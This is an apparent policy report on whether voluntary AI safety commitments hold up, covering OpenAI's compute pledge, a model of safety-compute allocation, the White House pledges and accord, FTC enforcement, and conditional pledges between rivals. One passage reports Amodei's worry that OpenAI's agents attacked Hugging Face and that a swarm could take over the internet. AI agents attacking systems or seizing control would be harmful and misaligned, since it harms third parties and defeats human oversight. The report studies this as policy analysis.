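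The last possibility suits a growing company best. The developer in the example could give alignment research nothing for three years, then deliver all 80 unit-years in the fourth by using a tenth of its capacity. If OpenAI's pledge allowed this, the company had until July 2027 to deliver and could not have been in breach in May 2024. Waiting makes the pledge smaller relative to the company and gives the company three more years to change its mind.

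The result also depends on what counts as safety work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's figure for the extra compute used by new monitoring. If that overhead applied to everything the company ran, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17%. A company that counted this towards its pledge would be most of the way to a fifth before doing any research on superhuman systems.

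### Why outsiders couldn't check

OpenAI's pledge had no agreed definition of which work would count toward it. Safety research is hard to separate from capability research, even for someone trying to be fair, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

Nobody outside OpenAI measured how much computing power went to safety either, and a company may not be able to measure this reliably itself. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for a single week to estimate that safety used about 6% of its research compute. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and doesn't plan it by individual workload. A minimum headcount, which Williams and Freund suggested for Anthropic's roadmap, would at least be easier to measure.

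OpenAI did not set aside any computing power for the Superalignment team. The team had to compete for it every quarter, and the executives who decided how much the team got also had products to launch. Kahn's sources said that once Sutskever had lost his influence, nobody on the team had the standing to argue for its share.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to meter a company's use of computing power. The company would log and classify every workload and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, so a company couldn't relabel ordinary research as safety research just by pointing to a side benefit. Dean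 and Larsen want companies to report through a channel that carries legal liability for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. In their example of a typical company, capability research takes 64% of compute, and research that doesn't improve capabilities takes only 4%. If the 6% error is a share of total compute, an auditor could confirm a large cut in capability research but could easily fail to notice if safety research stopped entirely. A cap on capability research therefore looks easier to enforce than a minimum for safety.

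Townhall's opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that developers spend at least 75% of their compute on serving users, and that evaluators inside the companies check that they do. Safety research would then have to compete with capability research for the other 25%.

### Choosing a share in advance

Even if compute use could be measured perfectly, someone would have to choose the percentage for safety research before knowing how well that research will work. Gan, an economist, studies this problem with a model in which a regulator divides one developer's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability research starts with 50%, safety research with 5% and customers with 45%. In the model, total compute doubles every six months, and at full speed the developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one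 that outperforms top human experts.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, at a rate proportional to

½ + ½√(s/0.05).

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share from 5% to 20% makes learning only 50% faster. The monthly risk of a catastrophic loss of control is

(h + kv)e^(−S),

where h is the danger of spending a month at a given level of capability, k is the danger of each step up in capability, and v is the speed of progress. More knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion.

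The regulator minimises the total risk, but it can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or take too much service away from customers. In the main case, the limit on lost service is 11.5% of what customers would have received during the 18 months. If all the extra compute comes from customers at a constant rate, the safety share can rise to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. The 75% is a judgement that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than an estimate from data.

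Spending the same budget earlier reduces the probability to 51%. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less while models are still weak. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Leaving most of the spending until the end, as OpenAI's wording may have allowed, is the opposite. (Gan's result would reverse only if safety research became much more productive as models improved, by more than a factor of three.)

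Gan then has the regulator choose one constant allocation without knowing which of 13 versions of the safety technology is real. In some versions, safety research is less productive, or its results lose value as models improve. In three, safety work also speeds up capability research, which Gan calls spillover. Regret is how many percentage points higher the probability of catastrophe is under the chosen allocation than under the best constant allocation for the real version. The regulator picks the allocation with the smallest worst-case regret.

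| After the 18 months, can customers use the compute freed from research? | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Worst regret | Worst regret without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 5.90 points | 0.00 points |
| No | 41% | 14% | 45% | 4.86 points | 0.15 points |

When the regulator can cut customers' service further, the worst regret reaches 8.36 points, but it never exceeds 0.28 without spillover from safety research to capabilities. Uncertainty about how productive the research will be is therefore a poor reason not to choose a share. It matters much more whether the regulator knows that spillover exists, because a regulator who knew this could require more research within the same limits. The difficulty of defining safety work therefore affects the choice of a percentage as well as its enforcement.

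An allocation can have low regret and still leave a high risk. In one version, where the danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen allocation leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe, and knowing the technology wouldn't have lowered it.

Gan also asks whether the extra compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. The answer depends partly on how much the developer already spends on research. In the main case, the compute should come from capability research if that research uses more than about 64% of the developer's total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes free users and some safety work.

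Gan's model assumes a single developer with no aims of its own and a regulator that can observe and enforce every use of compute. OpenAI's pledge failed to satisfy people because OpenAI was one of several developers, had its own aims, and faced no regulator with those powers. Gan's results can help someone choose what share of compute to reserve for safety, but they assume that a regulator can make the company stick to it.

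### One forum user's case for 25%

On 19 November 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong proposed a different way to choose the share. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to devote 25% of their computing power to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. ptd admits that the reasoning is heavily simplified.

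The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often takes at least 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The score of 205 comes from comparing the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about $700 billion, with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3–6 billion and which ptd considers arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. Chernobyl cost 117 to 233 times as much as the hack, or 6.9 to 7.9 doublings. The best public model at the time of the hack scored 169, so if danger doubles every 5 points, AI reaches the scale of Chernobyl at a score between 203 and 208.

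The result depends heavily on the assumption that danger doubles every 5 points, which ptd takes from an old relationship between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete. Longer tasks may bring more danger, but nothing shows that the two double together. If danger doubled every 3 points, the range would be 190–193, and if it took 10 points, the range would be 238–248. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because building a plant is a one-off expense and compute for safety is a continuing one.

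Tying the share to a measured capability is still useful, because the deadline comes sooner if progress speeds up. But ptd expects AI that outperforms top experts at a score of 210, only one doubling of danger after the deadline. In Gan's model, much of the safety work should come well before that. ptd concedes that 25% is not enough and mainly hopes to set a precedent for stronger commitments.

### Bonds for restoring mines

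The coal industry has a similar problem. A mining company earns money while it digs but has to restore the land later, when it would save money by abandoning it. The US Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 therefore requires a company to provide a reclamation bond before it gets a permit.

This is often a surety bond, in which a third party, the surety, promises to pay a set sum if the company doesn't restore the land. The company pays a regular premium and must normally reimburse the surety for any loss, so the surety has a reason to examine the company's finances and demand collateral. A company can also deposit cash or provide a letter of credit from a bank.

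The regulator sets the bond at what it would cost the government to finish the restoration, and releases it in stages. It can release up to 60% once the company has filled in and regraded the land, and more once plants are growing. It keeps the rest for at least five years after planting, or ten in dry areas, to see whether the plants survive. If the company fails, the regulator can collect the money and hire someone else.

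### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

The law had a large exception. States could let a financially strong company "self-bond", or promise to pay for the restoration itself, with no surety and often no collateral. A company qualified if it had a high credit rating or passed tests of its net worth and debts. If it stopped qualifying, it had 90 days to find another form of security.

In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources, one of the country's largest coal producers, that it no longer qualified for self-bonding. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, before the 90 days were up. Arch Coal and Peabody Energy followed within nine months. Together the three had more than $2 billion in self-bonds across several states, most of it in Wyoming.

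| Company | Bankruptcy filing | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Priority claim or other security that Wyoming negotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | August 2015 | $411 million | $61 million |
| Arch Coal | January 2016 | $486 million | $75 million |
| Peabody Energy | April 2016 | $728 million | $127 million |

During the bankruptcies, Wyoming therefore had better protection than an ordinary creditor for only about 16% of what the companies had guaranteed. The state could have ordered them to stop mining until they found proper bonds, but that would have cut off the income that was supposed to pay for the restoration. The financial tests had worked as written, but by the time a company failed them, it could no longer buy a bond from anyone else.

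The public did not pay the whole amount. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with outside security when they left bankruptcy. They could do this because their creditors wanted to keep the mines running, and a regulator can't count on that. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding.

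OpenAI's pledge was weaker than a self-bond. To self-bond, a coal company at least had to pass a financial test, and it owed specific work to a regulator that could sue.

### Trusts for dismantling reactors

Decommissioning a nuclear plant is also expensive and happens after the plant stops earning money. Since 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has not let owners cover this cost with a reserve in their own accounts. Most pay into an outside trust while the plant is running. This trust is separate from the insurance that covers reactor accidents.

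A trustee, usually a bank, holds the money. The commission's rules generally bar the trust from investing in the owner's shares or bonds. The owner can spend 3% of the required minimum on planning at any time. It can spend another 20% after it closes the plant and submits a decommissioning plan, and the rest once it submits a detailed cost estimate for the site. Owners must report on the fund at least every two years.

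Keeping the money in a separate trust protects it when the owner gets into financial trouble. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, went bankrupt in 2001 and again in 2019, and the decommissioning money stayed in trust. But a trust can still hold too little money. After the stock market fell in 2008, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls.

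### What an AI developer could set aside

A trust fund would help most with the decision whether to keep a safeguard. In the earlier invented example, a firm that drops its safeguard after a repeal saves 80 a year, made up of 50 in running costs and 30 in sales it would otherwise lose to rivals. If the firm has already paid the 50 into a trust fund that can only spend it on the safeguard, dropping the safeguard saves only 30. A firm that would lose 60 through damaged trust and departing staff would then keep the safeguard, even if its rivals dropped theirs. A surety bond that cost the firm another 30 if it dropped the safeguard would have the same result, because dropping it would then cost 90 and save 80.

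Neither arrangement solves the problem of getting a firm to spend the money in the first place. A firm that is already waiting to see whether a rule survives will be even less willing to lock up next year's money as well. Copying the mining law exactly would also create a problem, because its bonds guarantee a legal duty. If a legislature repeals that duty, the company can expect its bond back. An AI trust would have to keep the money for safety work after a repeal, and a developer could voluntarily write that requirement into the trust's terms.

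Holding the money outside the company and releasing it in stages would carry over easily, but checking the work would be much harder. An inspector can see whether grass is growing on a former mine, but a trustee can't easily tell whether a research project has made superhuman AI safer. The trustee could at least check that the money paid for projects on an agreed list, with outside researchers judging doubtful cases. The trust would also have to hold cash or contracts for future computing time, because nobody can store unused compute. And the company would have to promise not to cut its other safety spending by the same amount.

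The compute proposals from Townhall and from Dean and Larsen rely on inspection, or on inspection and liability, rather than on money set aside. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, calls on Congress to require "financial backstops" for frontier AI, along with licensing and testing. It objects that bonds and insurance assume a company can pay for harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. This is a good objection to relying on bonds that compensate victims, but a weaker one to a bond or trust that pays for safety work before any harm occurs.

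Companies already give some safety money away, which puts it even further out of their reach than a trust would. OpenAI granted $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The sum is small, and OpenAI notes that outside researchers often can't do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. But a trust could use such a fund as a backup, with the trustee giving outside researchers any safety money the company hadn't spent by a fixed date. The company could then no longer save money by putting the work off.

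## Pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI made its computing pledge to the public. Sixteen days later, on 21 July 2023, it and six other companies made a set of safety pledges to Joe Biden's administration. In September 2026 several of the same companies signed another set with Donald Trump, and neither set carried a penalty for breaking it.

A promise to a government may be harder to drop than one in a blog post, but only while officials are interested enough to ask awkward questions and threaten regulation. That interest can end when the administration changes.

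### What the companies promised in 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Under the two on safety, companies would have their own staff and outside experts red-team new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and would share information about risks with each other and with governments. Under the two on security, they would protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and reward outsiders who report flaws.

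The remaining four pledges are about public trust. Companies pledged to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, research social risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. Not all the pledges are costly safety commitments. A company could save money by not guarding its model weights, but a company that builds a system to detect cancer is developing a product.

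Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House pledges in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In the July version, the commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore release a model without testing it and still meet its commitments. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

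The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Read literally, this means the pledges would continue indefinitely if a policy reversal prevented those regulations. But it's only a statement of intent, and the White House described the pledges as a first step towards binding rules. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger (2026) that the administration had known pledges would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order.

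### How well the companies kept them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on the 2023 pledges. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scores all 16 companies on each. A company earns a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, show that it has done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

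The companies scored an average of 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
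| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The 92% overstates how well companies did, because those that make no audio or images got full marks by default. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The figure for weight security is uncertain because the abstract gives 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed results give 23%, with ten at zero. The higher figure gives Palantir full marks, and the lower one gives it none.

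The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, 69% to 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the pledges suited the July group's business better.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they red-teamed for all the listed risks or shared non-public information with the government. This is what one would expect if companies mostly keep promises that benefit them commercially, but the study can't establish that, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. A company with excellent security also has good reasons to keep the details private.

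The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their pledges, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for child protection by working with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The study also can't separate what companies did because of the pledges from what they would have done anyway.

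### After January 2025

The study's evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it covers only the period when the administration that had asked for the pledges was still in power. It doesn't show whether companies kept paying for them afterwards.

Trump's repeal of the executive order left the pledges in place, since the companies had made them voluntarily. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic said it still stood by them. By August it had a page listing what it had done on each of its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that page as a model for other companies.

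Removing a pledge from a website saves a company almost no money, so the episode is weak evidence about safety spending. It does show how easily a company can make a pledge less visible. Even under Biden, nobody in government was responsible for tracking these pledges, and an outside group noticed the change.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. It describes four layers of control that each company should have:

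1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

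Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who came to the White House that day but didn't sign. Both of their companies had signed in 2023.

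The 2026 accord goes further than the 2023 pledges on oversight, because it involves auditors and directors. It is weaker on disclosure, because its reports go to a board committee, whereas the 2023 companies promised public reports on their safety tests. Sanger writes that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, but the clause on outside review mentions only an auditor or evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately promised embedded evaluators.

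Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its main sentence begins "we believe each company should implement", which is an opinion about what companies ought to do. The strongest wording comes near the end, where the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires these controls (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Taken at face value, they are promising to keep the safeguards through any change in policy, but the accord gives nobody the power to enforce the promise.

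### A test from foreign-investment agreements

The US government already has a way of judging companies' promises. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies for threats to national security. It can allow a risky deal if the parties accept conditions, such as limits on who may see sensitive data. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

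A former CFIUS official applies this test to the accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official says nobody can show that a company has broken a promise written with "believe" or "should", so any government lawyer would replace those words with "will" or "shall". The accord uses "will" for the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards, which might also give them some cover against antitrust claims.

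The same test works for the 2023 pledges.

| Test | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Name specific practices, but set no required level for most | Describes who checks the controls, but not what the controls must achieve |
| Verifiable | Promise public reports on major new models, and little evidence on anything else | Provides for an outside auditor, but the company chooses it and the results can stay private |
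| Monitorable | No official tracked compliance | The White House has met the companies, but has not explained how it will monitor them |
| Enforceable | No penalties | No penalties |

Better drafting would fix some of this, but the last row depends on bargaining power. CFIUS can demand strict terms because the companies want their deal to go through, and it can recommend that the president block it. It can also fine a company that breaks an agreement. The White House had no approval to withhold in September 2026, because no federal law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. It could have gained some bargaining power by, for example, making the four layers a condition of government contracts.

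### What has happened under the accord

In October the companies described their progress in fairly general terms to the Associated Press, and the Los Angeles Times carried the report. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Meta pointed to new standards for training and releasing models and to changes in how its board works. Google referred to a statement by its chief executive that the company tests its models appropriately. Nvidia and xAI did not respond. The White House did not directly answer when asked how it would monitor the companies' progress.

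The accord became more specific on 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates the White House announced afterwards. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

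These dates are an improvement because anyone with access to the facts can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether its controls are "robust". But each company can still write its own minimum standards, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't prescribe a common auditor or testing method.

### How a voluntary promise can become binding

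A company that makes a public promise and quietly breaks it may be deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can sue over deceptive practices even if the promise was voluntary.

Under its 1983 policy, the FTC has to show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably, and that the point is material, meaning likely to affect what customers choose or do. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

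An FTC order can last much longer than the promise that led to it. In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises, and the settlement placed the company under a 20-year order. Breaking such an order can lead to fines, which the FTC usually can't impose for a first deceptive statement. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

The FTC would have difficulty enforcing the accord this way. A promise that contains no definite fact can't mislead a customer about one, and courts tend to dismiss vague boasts as ordinary salesmanship. "Robust internal controls," for example, has no agreed meaning. The promises to have an auditor and a board committee are easier to test. So are the December deadlines, but the White House announced those, so the FTC would have to link them to something the companies themselves told the public.

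A company could also argue that it made its promise to the president and that people choosing a chatbot never relied on it. Meta would have a harder time arguing this because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted that the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended, which sounds like a message to customers. The FTC also generally presumes that safety claims matter to customers.

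Deception law does little to stop a company from openly dropping a promise. Once the company clearly tells the public it will no longer do something, customers have no reason to expect it. The law therefore gives companies much more reason to be honest about their safeguards than to keep them.

### Enforcement and politics

The strength of even a clear promise depends on how likely somebody is to enforce it. In the earlier invented example, a firm saves 80 a year by dropping a safeguard after a repeal. Suppose it would do so secretly, and an FTC case would cost it 200 in legal fees, remedies and lost trust. If the chance of a case is 40%, the expected cost is 80, which cancels the saving. If a new administration cuts the chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to 20.

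The FTC's priorities do change like this. In 2024, under Biden, it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and obtained an order against the company. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. Trump later made him chairman and dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, and in December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside. The case shows that even a formal order may not survive a change of government, although it was not about a broken safety promise.

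Ferguson's FTC has nevertheless opened the most serious federal inquiry into the developers so far. Soon after the accord was signed, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. In mid-October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*.

Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC wants records of safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and it plans to question senior executives. The marketing materials are particularly relevant because a deception case would compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The inquiry does not yet test whether the accord binds anyone, because a subpoena is not a charge and many of the incidents happened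 before the companies signed the accord.

Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force. The administration that negotiated the accord therefore has considerable influence over whether anyone enforces it. States are less exposed to this problem because they have their own consumer protection laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in the same week as the subpoenas.

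### The case for voluntary pledges

Supporters of the accord argue that the realistic alternative was no agreement. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Speed does matter, because passing a law can take longer than building a developer's next model.

Flexibility is another advantage. Legislators have to guess which safeguards will work, and a bad guess can be hard to undo. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord because it requires companies to show an outside specialist that their methods are sound but doesn't make them follow a detailed government rulebook. Cato still has doubts, because a new company that hasn't signed has no duties and the accord doesn't limit how the government may punish companies that have signed. A company can't easily plan its spending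 if it doesn't know whether a good audit will protect it.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford argues that pledges can also make later legislation easier. Airlines, for example, voluntarily adopted safety practices that later became the basis of federal regulation. Legislators have less reason to fear that requiring a safeguard will backfire if they can see it working at several companies.

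Pledges may also help people who sue after an accident. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care and often looks at what others in the industry do. If most developers hire outside testers, one that doesn't may have trouble explaining why. A company's own pledge can also be evidence that it knew about a danger and thought the precaution feasible.

This could matter after a repeal, because private lawsuits don't depend on who runs the FTC. Developers could still be held liable even if they all dropped a safeguard together. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless.

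The drawback is that somebody has to be hurt first and then prove that the missing safeguard caused the harm. The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to keep their pledges vague, which makes the pledges less useful for other purposes.

Critics doubt that pledges will become law quickly enough, or that companies will keep them in the meantime. Wildeford supports voluntary pledges as a starting point, but notes that Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Aviation had decades to turn its habits into rules. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" when only weeks separate one generation of models from the next. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, objected in the same article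 that a company can pressure its internal safety team, and also outside evaluators, because it hires them.

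## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

Each company that signed the White House accord can keep or drop its part regardless of what the others do. During 2026 the developers also began to discuss conditional commitments, which depend on what rivals do. These could help firms keep their safeguards. In the earlier hypothetical example, a firm loses 30 a year in sales if it keeps its safeguard while its rivals drop theirs. If the firms could rely on each other to keep their safeguards, they would avoid that loss without needing a law.

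### From the July letter to Amodei's plan

In July 2026 the leading developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A developer under that pressure might be willing to slow down if the others did too, but not alone.

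On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. By "pacing" he didn't mean halting. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

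1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and can report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

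Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) also supported the plan.

A promise can therefore spread between rivals without any of them making it conditional. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he encourages this by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that cost little compared with losing recruits. A long delay to a new model is much harder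 to spread this way.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also admitted no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it said pooled or government funding would be better.

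Anthropic's arrangement with the non-profit METR, which began in October, is the closest thing to what Amodei promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing what they cover.

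Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is creating three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval before they publish anything. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier and reviewed one chapter of a Risk Report.

OpenAI had made less progress and was still finalising its contracts. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but thinks neither company has delivered full employee-like access. Even a company with nothing shameful to hide has valuable methods to protect, and evaluators often need to see those methods.

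On 30 November Amodei announced two further steps, both unconditional. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next large training run from November to January, and would delay it further if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by then. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

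The gap between 14 days and 60 roughly shows how much more Anthropic will do if everyone must than it will do alone. Olle Häggström, a mathematician and critic of the AI race, finds the voluntary offer hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI starts improving itself. Waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, while the proposed law would add between 360 and 540.

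### Promises that tighten, loosen or wait

A company can tie its promise to its rivals in several ways, and the differences matter when one of those rivals behaves badly.

A company can promise to do more if its rivals do more, as Anthropic did when it promised to match competitors' safeguards in some circumstances. If the rivals do nothing, the company's existing safeguards stay the same.

A developer can reserve the right to do less if its rivals do less. OpenAI added a clause like this to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer released a model with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more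 protective than the other developer. Those conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which didn't require Anthropic to stay more protective than its rival.

A company can also make a promise that takes effect only once enough others have signed. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices, recommends this for measures that would help if every frontier developer took them but would be costly and ineffective for one alone. The company should commit to act if it gets assurance that the others will too, and should explain what would count as assurance. Otherwise, it can always say that the assurance it received was not good enough.

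Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe what such an agreement could require. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and the others, once notified, pause similar work. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The other developers' duty to pause depends on a rival's test result rather than on whether the rival has signed. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a formal agreement, a single auditor for all the developers, or a law.

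### Signing only if everyone signs

In economics, an assurance contract is one that takes effect only when enough people have joined. Crowdfunding often works this way. Backers pledge money for a project, and nobody pays if the pledges fall short of the target.

In this invented example, three labs are racing. The table shows one lab's results compared with what it gets if all three keep racing.

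| What the lab does | What the other two do | Result for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Race | 0 |
| Slows | Slow | +30 |
| Slows | Race | −40 |
| Races | Slow | +50 |

A lab that promises to slow down whatever its two rivals do gains 30 if both follow and loses 40 if neither does. Leaving aside the case where only one follows, the promise is worth making only if the chance that both will follow is above 57%.

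If the lab signs a contract that takes effect only when all three have signed, it can't end up slowing down alone. If any of them refuses, all three keep racing and the lab gets 0, the same as if it hadn't signed. If all three sign and comply, it gets 30. So as long as the signers keep their word, the lab risks nothing by signing.

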